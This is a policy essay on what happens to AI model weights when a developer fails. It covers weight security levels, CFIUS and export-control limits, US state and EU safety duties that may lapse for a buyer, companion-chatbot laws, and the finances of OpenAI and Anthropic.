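*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for weights. Each level corresponds to a more capable kind of attacker than the last, with a rough upper limit on what that attacker would spend on one operation.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
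| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | Up to $1 billion |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading, well-funded AI companies at about SL3, which is the essay's judgement, not RAND's. Smaller companies, which fail more often, are probably below that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

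A company can also drop a security level without changing any of its equipment. Stopping insiders depends on people who review unusual downloads and on rules that require two employees to approve access. When only three engineers are left, two of them may routinely approve each other's requests. The company might still be able to stop amateurs, but it may no longer merit the rating it had when it was healthy.

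Penalties are unlikely to help much once a company is collapsing. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares security rules in seven industrial compliance schemes and describes ways to apply similar rules to AI. Under the strictest approach, the government would inspect high-risk developers and punish violations. Under a looser one, an industry body would certify companies and could withdraw the certificate. A company that is about to close has little to fear from a fine it can't pay or the loss of a certificate it no longer needs. Inspectors could still help by checking the files before the staff leave.

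Hardware might eventually protect weights with less reliance on staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes chips that would enforce the protection themselves. Such chips could keep working after the security team had left, although someone would still have to control the keys.

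### Can the US government stop a foreign buyer?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign takeover of a US business. A 2018 law confirms that this includes deals arising from a bankruptcy. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or undo it after it has closed.

When the US battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts company, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million. A123 sold its military contracts separately to a US company, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States then cleared the rest of the sale. A bankrupt AI developer could similarly sell its ordinary products abroad and keep a sensitive model in the US. But if the products and the sensitive model use the same base weights, the company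 can't separate them as easily as it could two factories.

A full review takes time. The committee has 45 days for a first look, another 45 for an investigation and, if the case goes to the president, 15 more for a decision:

45 + 45 + 15 = 105 days

Character.AI planned to go from filing to auction in 50 days. A company losing millions of dollars a month may prefer a slightly lower bid from a US buyer to a higher foreign bid that needs a long review. The committee can therefore affect an auction without opening a case.

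The committee's powers are weaker when no business changes hands. It reviews foreign control of US businesses and some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. A buyer who takes only a weights file, or a non-exclusive licence to it, can argue that it hasn't acquired a business, while one who takes the staff, customers and models clearly has. Foreign investors in a US fund will usually fall outside the committee's powers too if they gain neither control nor access to technical information. This is one reason the identity of the investors behind Smirks and Pangs mattered.

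UK law covers technology more directly. Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can review purchases of intellectual property and licences to use it. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although no company had failed and no business was being sold.

An order to undo a deal may come too late, because the buyer could already have copied the weights. The committee therefore has to act before the buyer receives the files, but a company in a hurry may not tell it about the deal in advance.

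### How TuSimple's technology moved towards China

Technology can also go abroad without being sold at auction. TuSimple, a self-driving truck developer based in San Diego, had operations and investors in China. In February 2022 it signed an agreement with the US government that limited access to its technology from China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that TuSimple had sent a large amount of technical data to Foton, a truck maker owned by the Beijing government, soon after signing the agreement.

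TuSimple announced in late 2023 that it was closing most of its US operations, and left the Nasdaq in early 2024. It later renamed itself CreateAI and turned to animation and video games. Its co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, who had lost control of the company, went to court to try to stop it from moving its remaining money to China.

TuSimple was not bankrupt when it left the US market, as it still had hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main dispute over technology began well before the closure. But the case shows two limits of foreign-investment review. A company with an overseas office can move files internally, without a buyer for regulators to review. And an agreement with the government depends heavily on employees obeying it and reporting violations, which is harder to ensure once the US staff have gone.

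### The export control that never took effect

In January 2025 the Biden administration added an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use means having both civilian and military uses), according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), didn't think any existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

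A developer would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and for most destinations the agency would normally have refused. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one, with training operations as the measure. A company could also adapt an open-weight model without triggering the control, as long as its own training stayed within a limit:

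Limit = the larger of 10²⁵ operations and 10% of the training operations

The control, which was aimed at a handful of leading laboratories, would therefore have missed most of the companies likely to fail. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations, so models like those Character.AI probably made by fine-tuning open weights would have been exempt.

The AI Diffusion rule never took practical effect. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explained that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the specific control on weights.

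The repeal probably weakened foreign-investment review too. Some foreign buyers must notify the committee if they would need an export licence for the company's technology. Without export controls on model weights, a developer's models are less likely to require this notification.

More general export rules remain, including those on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and military uses, though it is less certain how they apply to a weights file. A government can also write to a company to try to stop a particular transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a provision in the new rule that lets the agency tell an individual company that it needs a licence to send specified items to particular people or places. This is flexible, but officials have to know about the transfer first, and they could easily miss a small company's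 bankruptcy.

The November rule is mainly about chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million on the US government's scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre GPU, scores 15,824 on that scale:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 GPUs

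Mistral's examples for running Large 4 use eight GPUs. A Chinese company that bought a failed developer's weights could therefore run a private copy with far less computing power than the limit allows. The rule is a bigger obstacle to training a new frontier model or serving many users.

### What the government did to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can cut off access to a model quickly. At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the US. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it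 switched off both models for everyone that day.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

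The order's legality was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Its published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that such access was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. No court therefore decided in that case whether the order was lawful.

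The order also didn't address ownership. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and the government didn't seize them, order their deletion or choose a new owner. If a bankrupt laboratory received a similar order, its trustee could presumably still sell the model to a US company. But the buyer would need licences before its foreign engineers could work on the model, which could greatly reduce the price. The trustee might also have to restrict what foreign bidders could see, since showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as an export.

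Anthropic also had engineers who could switch off the models and lawyers who could negotiate. A company with neither might take days to comply. An order of this kind works only on systems that a law-abiding company controls, so it wouldn't affect a thief with a copy or a model already published. The newspaper Dawn reported that the episode increased interest in open-weight models, partly because no government can withdraw them. It also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, but most of that period came before the order.

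### How long does an old model stay dangerous?

A stolen model gives a thief an advantage only if it can do something that free, open-weight models can't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at "only several months".

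Suppose a company files for bankruptcy on the day it releases a model that matches the best in the world. Character.AI expected to take 80 days, or about 2.6 months, from filing to completing its sales. On the same timetable, the new model's remaining lead over open models would be:

4 − 2.6 = 1.4 months

If the model was four months old when the company filed for bankruptcy, it would have no lead left. Most failing companies don't have a model that matches the best in the world, so for them theft is mainly a commercial and privacy problem.

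If free models are only months behind, stolen weights alone would rarely save a rival country years of work on general abilities. A common warning about theft therefore looks too strong for those abilities. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, suggests that a rival country could erase potentially years of technological disadvantage by stealing weights. A thief who also took the training code and research notes could gain more, because those would help with the next model.

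Running costs reduce the value of stolen weights less than is sometimes argued, because they are a much bigger obstacle to serving the public than to running one private copy, which may be all an attacker needs. Even a model that needed 80 GPUs would cost only about $234,000 a month to run at the rental price given earlier, which is within the million-dollar budget that RAND attributes to a criminal gang.

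The four-month estimate is also an average across many abilities, so an open model can be ahead at one task and far behind at another. CBS News reported that Moonshot claims its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software from scratch, but accepts that it trails the best closed models overall. A closed model could also have a dangerous skill that no open model matches for years.

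Open developers might also stop publishing their most capable models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China won't want them to be open either. The best open model could then fall further behind closed models in hacking or biology. A stolen model would stay dangerous for longer, because its advantage over open models lasts until somebody publishes an equivalent.

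A company's most dangerous files may be models it keeps for internal use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds. Some have no trained refusals, so that researchers can measure what the model can do. Developers train others to misbehave, and give still others extra training on dangerous material to find the upper limit of their abilities. A thief who took one of these wouldn't have to remove its safeguards, and a trustee might mistake it for an ordinary old checkpoint.

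Ordinary test results may not identify these risks either. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that a proper worst-case test of an open-weight model has to cover what the model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm, and that few developers test for this. A thief could retrain a stolen model in the same way. A failing company should therefore have its remaining researchers identify any models with unusual abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, and take them offline before it gives bidders or contractors access to its systems.

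## Which safety duties pass to the new owner?

A company that lawfully buys a capable model may owe fewer safety duties than the company that made it. Three US states have passed laws for the most advanced models, but all three regulate companies that trained one, so they usually don't cover a company that only bought one. EU law probably covers more buyers, though its wording also leaves a gap. Laws on companion chatbots, by contrast, apply to whoever runs the service.

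### Duties on a company, a model or a use

A law can place a safety duty on a company, a model or a particular use of a model. A company's duty does not pass to someone who buys only its assets, unless the buyer meets the law's test itself. A duty on a model passes to any new owner of the weights, as the repealed US export control would have done. A duty on a use applies to whoever uses the model that way, so a buyer takes it on when it starts running the service.

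*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should mainly target companies. One of its reasons is that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model under a bill California was then considering. Another reason is that some risks come from the company itself, such as careless vetting of staff or poor protection of research secrets.

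Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to medicines, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank as well as its products.

A bankruptcy sale supports their argument because the weights stay the same but the people who monitored the model may have gone, so the risk depends on who owns it. But their sample law would cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a newcomer that bought a frontier model for $50 million would be far below the limit.

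They consider companies that split up to stay under the limit, and reply that courts can treat firms under common control as one. They don't discuss sales to an unrelated buyer, where that wouldn't help. They also accept that rules for the largest companies may be too narrow if dangerous abilities spread to weaker models, and admit they lack "any very good answer" to this.

### An invented sale

Alder is a fictional US developer that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and had $700 million in revenue in 2026. It goes bankrupt early in 2027. That June it sells the model's weights, code and test records to Finch, a new company with no revenue and a dozen engineers. Finch plans to offer the model to businesses in the US and the EU.

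Alder keeps its duties until the sale closes. It is still the company that trained the model, and section 959(b) requires a bankrupt company to follow state law while it operates its property.

### Would the three state laws cover Finch?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

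The laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and describe the companies they cover in similar words. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the California law regulates those that "trained or initiated the training of" such a model. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of".

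Finch has done neither, so none of the three laws clearly covers it. Its lack of revenue doesn't matter at this stage, because revenue only separates ordinary frontier developers from "large" ones, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

In New York, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and register with the state. California divides duties between the two groups in a similar way, according to the official summary of its law reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, which neither New York nor California requires,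 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Finch might become a frontier developer by training the model further. Suppose it fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations. New York counts the original training and later fine-tuning together when it decides whether a model is covered:

3 × 10²⁶ + 1 × 10²³ = 3.001 × 10²⁶ operations

The adapted model is therefore a frontier model, but Finch probably isn't a frontier developer. New York's definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and Finch used a thousandth of that amount. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose computing power counts, so Illinois would have a somewhat better argument that Finch is a frontier developer.

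The form of the deal can change which duties apply. If Finch's investors bought Alder's shares instead, Alder would still be the company that trained the model, and its 2026 revenue would keep it a large developer for the rest of 2027. Its status in 2028 would depend on its 2027 revenue. If another large frontier developer bought the weights, its own safety framework would have to cover them. These laws therefore stop covering the model when a newcomer buys the weights, and newcomers are the buyers least likely to have a safety team.

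The main penalties in New York and Illinois are fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. They apply only to large developers, so even a newcomer that trained its own frontier model would be unlikely to face them.

### Registration and unreleased models

New York's registration rules require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", which suggests that legislators wanted the state to know about sales. But the rules list only the developer's own name, addresses, major owners and contacts as contents of the statement. The state office can require more information, so it could also ask for the buyer's name.

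Another provision allows a fine of $1,000 a day if "any person" operates a "large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define, in the state without filing the required disclosure. New York could argue that "any person" includes Finch. Finch would reply that only large frontier developers are required to file. Finch has the better argument, though a cautious buyer might file anyway. Illinois's law has nearly the same wording and the same problem.

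A sale could also trigger a duty for Alder if it had never released the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification and copying. Handing the weights to a buyer seems to fit that definition. As a large developer, Alder would then have to publish a report, including summaries of its risk assessments, before or when it transferred the files. But the definition excludes transfers made mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate the model, and Finch might say it bought the weights for that purpose.

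### The clause New York dropped

The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act dealt with sales directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have made anyone who received "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model its large developer, provided that the seller kept none of those rights. Finch would have taken on Alder's duties even if it had no revenue and had trained no models itself.

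An amendment removed that clause. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revenue test replaced the old definition of a large developer, which depended on spending on computing. The clause about transfers was part of that old definition. National Law Review attributes the new threshold to the governor's wish to match California, so the clause may have been removed as a side effect rather than to exempt buyers.

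A seller could have avoided the lost clause by keeping a minor right in the model, which would have left the duties with a bankrupt company. The clause also wouldn't have applied to most licence-and-hire deals, because the original developer keeps ownership. And if the law doesn't recognise intellectual property in weights, a buyer might have argued that it had received none.

The New York clause sensibly covered only a buyer that took over all the seller's rights to the model. A law that covered everyone who acquired a frontier model's weights would apply to thousands of people who downloaded an open-weight model. A new version of the clause could cover anyone who buys the developer's controlling interest in a frontier model, even if the seller or its licensees keep some rights.

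The amendment also removed a duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It also narrowed which incidents developers must report. The 2025 version counted theft or accidental release of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version counts unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied Alder's weights during its collapse but had not yet hurt anyone, Alder would probably not have to report the theft to New York.

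How much this gap matters depends on the model. If Finch bought a model that free ones had already surpassed, its exemption would make little difference to public safety, and Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably want to spare small companies and save regulators' time. The case for covering the buyer is stronger when the model is close to the frontier. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. That passage is about small developers, but small buyers raise the same concern.

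### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts most duties on the "provider". For a general-purpose model like Alder's, that is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, regardless of revenue. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Alder's used 30 times that number. Its provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

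It is less clear that Finch would be the provider. Finch didn't develop the model, and the Act defines placing on the market as making something available in the EU for the first time. If Alder already sold the model there, Finch could argue that it didn't place it on the market either. The European Commission would probably reject this argument, because it would leave nobody responsible once Alder had dissolved. Similarly, if a developer keeps a model out of the EU but another company builds it into a product and sells that product there, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

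A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The guidelines suggest a limit of one third of the computing power used for the original training:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 1 × 10²⁶ operations

Finch's fine-tuning is a thousandth of that. A chaotic bankruptcy could easily leave a modifier unable to find or estimate the original figure. The limit for a model with systemic risk is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Finch would still be well below it. A company that exceeds the limit for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, while one that exceeds the limit for a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties.

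The Act is clearer about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though most of the rules for them don't apply yet. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The previous provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, but a company in liquidation may have nobody left to do so.

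Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documents available to regulators for ten years. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then, the member state where it is established must set rules for keeping them available. This is one of the few AI laws that cover a developer's failure. But the rule serves regulators and doesn't entitle a buyer to a copy. Each country also decides who stores the documents and who pays for it.

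Article 18 doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. For those, a developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years. Alder's representative could still have the documentation after Alder shut down, but might stop work if nobody paid for it.

| Law | What Finch owes after the sale | What lapses | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
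| California SB 53 | Probably nothing | Alder's framework, reports and whistleblower duties | Whether fine-tuning could bring Finch in, though probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably nothing | Alder's framework, reports and registration | Whether "any person" includes Finch |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably nothing | Alder's reports, registration and whistleblower duties, plus the framework and audits due from 2028 | Whether "any person" includes Finch, and whose computing power counts |
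| EU AI Act, the model itself | Probably a provider's full duties | Alder's duties, in practice, once it dissolves | Whether Finch places the model on the market |
| EU AI Act, a high-risk product sold under Finch's name | A provider's duties, once the rules apply | Alder's role as provider of that product | Who supplies the old records |

### Do voluntary safety promises bind a buyer?

Developers also make safety promises that no law requires, such as testing each model before release or letting outside experts examine it. A buyer of assets normally takes on only the obligations it agrees to, so Finch could ignore Alder's published promises. If Finch's investors bought Alder's shares instead, Alder would still be bound by any contractual promises, but its new owners could usually change the voluntary ones.

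Some promises are harder to drop. If Finch takes over a customer contract that requires security tests or prompt warning of incidents, it must meet those terms along with the rest. If it leaves Alder's safety promises on its website and doesn't keep them, regulators could accuse it of deceiving customers. A settlement with a regulator may expressly cover successors, though a buyer might argue that it isn't bound after a "free and clear" sale.

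Agreements with government testers would probably end. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give a US government institute access to new models before release. If Alder had a similar agreement, the institute would need a new one with Finch unless Alder could transfer the existing agreement and Finch accepted it.

State laws make some promises enforceable while those laws cover the developer. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So even a large developer that bought Alder's model could apply its own, weaker framework, as long as that framework addressed the required subjects.

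### What the buyer may not know

Even if Finch wants to run the model responsibly, it may lack the information to do so. Alder's safety team knew which attacks had got past the filters and which alerts were usually false. It may also have known that a reassuring test result came from a badly designed test. The files Finch bought may contain little of this information.

A buyer can't rely on the state to supply missing safety information. New York will collect incident reports from developers and, usually every three months, summaries of their assessments of risky internal uses. But it can't release the reports in response to public-records requests, and its annual report will contain only anonymous, combined figures. The office may share individual reports with other government bodies, but the law has no procedure for giving them to a new owner. State officials could therefore know about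 a dangerous fault in Alder's model while Finch did not.

The published reports would help Finch only a little. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments in them, but can remove details to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the removed information for five years, but the law doesn't name anyone to keep it if the developer closes. A trustee who saw no value in the files might ask the court for permission to destroy them, as BlockFi did with its customer data.

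Finch's best protection is the sale contract, in which it can ask for the raw test results, the filters' settings, the full incident history and, as far as privacy law allows, a list of accounts Alder banned for misuse. It can also pay former staff to help for a few months, much as Disney is helping Character.AI. It should do this before the auction if possible, because the engineers may be unreachable by the time the sale closes. A buyer that gets none of this should test the model as if it were new before offering it to anyone.

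### Companion-chatbot laws and Character.AI's buyer

The frontier laws almost certainly don't apply to Smirks and Pangs, the company due to buy Character.AI's platform. It didn't train the models, which are probably adaptations of other developers' work. Laws on companion chatbots matter much more in this case.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a companion-chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The operator must have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators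 to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person.

These duties don't depend on who trained the model or how much money the operator makes. Smirks and Pangs would owe them as soon as it ran the service, even if it replaced every model it had bought. Qazinform reports that the attorneys general also cited chatbot laws in four states that take effect the day after the sale is due to close. California and New York already had laws in force, so the ones cited for those two states are presumably newer.

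Beyond compliance with these laws, the states are seeking terms that would stop a buyer from weakening existing safety measures, according to CoastTV. Such terms matter because Character.AI has gone further than SB 243 requires. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, although SB 243 allows such conversations if the operator takes the required precautions. A new owner short of revenue could be tempted to allow them again, and excluding minors' accounts from the sale wouldn't by itself prevent minors from opening new ones.

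The judge could make the current restrictions binding by including them in the sale order, most easily if the buyer agreed. The buyer of 23andMe made comparable promises about customers' privacy as part of its purchase. The terms would have to be specific, because a promise to keep "high safety standards" would be hard to enforce. The states could check a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, for example, by opening test accounts. The order should also give the states a right to enforce it, because the bankruptcy court will eventually close the case and Character.AI will have no staff to complain if the buyer violates the terms.

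## What would happen to the weights if OpenAI or Anthropic failed?

As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both operating, neither had filed for bankruptcy, and investors valued each at more than $1 trillion. The AI companies that have failed so far mostly had small or adapted models that a buyer could replace. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have secret frontier weights, and some of the world's largest technology companies already run their models or have rights to them.

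### How likely is failure?

Neither company's 2026 results are audited. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about what it told investors. Anthropic's come mainly from its share prospectus, where results for part of a year are normally unaudited.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, but it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. The lower estimate probably leaves out some costs, because it matches OpenAI's "adjusted" margin of −109%.

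OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It recently raised $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). At the rate expected for 2027, the full $20 billion would last six months. OpenAI also has cash from earlier rounds, but it will clearly need more.

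Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and PYMNTS puts its operating loss at $567 million. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but that figure is a poor measure of cash losses. About $80 billion of losses in the first half came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had become more valuable, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

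Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its shares began trading in November. Anthropic (2026) then received $91.6 billion from the public offering and about $26 billion from a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies. Before fees and any spending in the meantime, that makes:

$131 billion + $91.6 billion + $26 billion = about $249 billion

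People who expect trouble point to what the companies have promised to spend. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than three times that cash. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged in two months (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). It had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). If investors lost confidence in AI generally, OpenAI would struggle to raise money just when it needed it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

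The opposing case is that both companies have fast-growing products and could reduce their losses by training fewer new models. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers. Suppliers would rather renegotiate a contract than lose one of their biggest customers. Even at a tenth of its current valuation, either company would attract buyers long before a court had to sell it.

Anthropic therefore looks very unlikely to run out of money soon. OpenAI depends much more on investors' patience, but a merger or a sale of shares at a lower price seems more likely than bankruptcy. In either case, the weights would stay with the company or pass to the buyer with the rest of the business. The rest of this section covers the less likely case, in which the company can't pay its debts.

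### What Microsoft could keep if OpenAI failed

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27% of it in October 2025, when the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would last through 2032. These rights cover model architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code, so Microsoft has permission to run and adapt OpenAI's released models.

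Microsoft has weaker rights to "research IP", the agreement's term for the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Those rights end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Without these methods, Microsoft could keep running an existing model but would have to use its own techniques to train the next one.

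It is unclear what rights Microsoft has to OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI's announcement counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, which suggests that Microsoft has rights to them for now. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not have access to the weights of any models considered research. The question matters because a laboratory's most capable model may be unreleased.

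Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). Two months earlier, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft still described its licence as exclusive. The announcement of the amendment doesn't mention research IP.

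While Microsoft's licence was exclusive, a buyer of OpenAI's weights in a bankruptcy might have been able to do little with them without Microsoft's agreement. Now the buyer could use the models and license them to others, though Microsoft could compete by offering the same models until 2033.

OpenAI or a trustee might try to reject the agreement. Microsoft could then use section 365(n) to keep its rights through 2032. Any royalties it still owed might be small, because the amendment ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. But Microsoft would have no clear claim to a model that OpenAI trained after the filing, and couldn't make OpenAI help it run earlier models. It might also lack the right to use the name ChatGPT, since the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property leaves out trademarks.

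Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so it almost certainly has working copies. Businesses that use the models through Azure could therefore keep using them if OpenAI failed. But the state laws on frontier models might not cover Microsoft's use of them, because Microsoft didn't train them.

### Who has copies of Claude?

Anthropic's Claude models have no publicly known equivalent of Microsoft's licence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

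A cloud company can host a complete copy of a model without having any right to use it for its own purposes. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer can't access. Anthropic allows Amazon to use the copy of its model to answer customers' requests, but Amazon may not be allowed to use it to build a competing model or keep offering it after the contract ends.

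If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would prevent Amazon from taking control of the weights, but Amazon probably wouldn't have to delete its copy immediately. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a creditor doesn't violate the stay's main provision on control of property just by keeping property it already had. A trustee could still demand the copy under another section of the Bankruptcy Code.

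The hosting contracts could blur this distinction. A contract that lets Amazon run Claude for customers may include a limited licence to the software. If a trustee rejected the contract, Amazon could argue that section 365(n) lets it continue serving Claude until the contract would have expired. The outcome would depend on terms that are not public, such as whether Anthropic can order Amazon to switch off a model.

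| Developer | Partner | Publicly known role | Known right to keep using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Cloud supplier, seller, shareholder | Yes, through 2032 for models and products |
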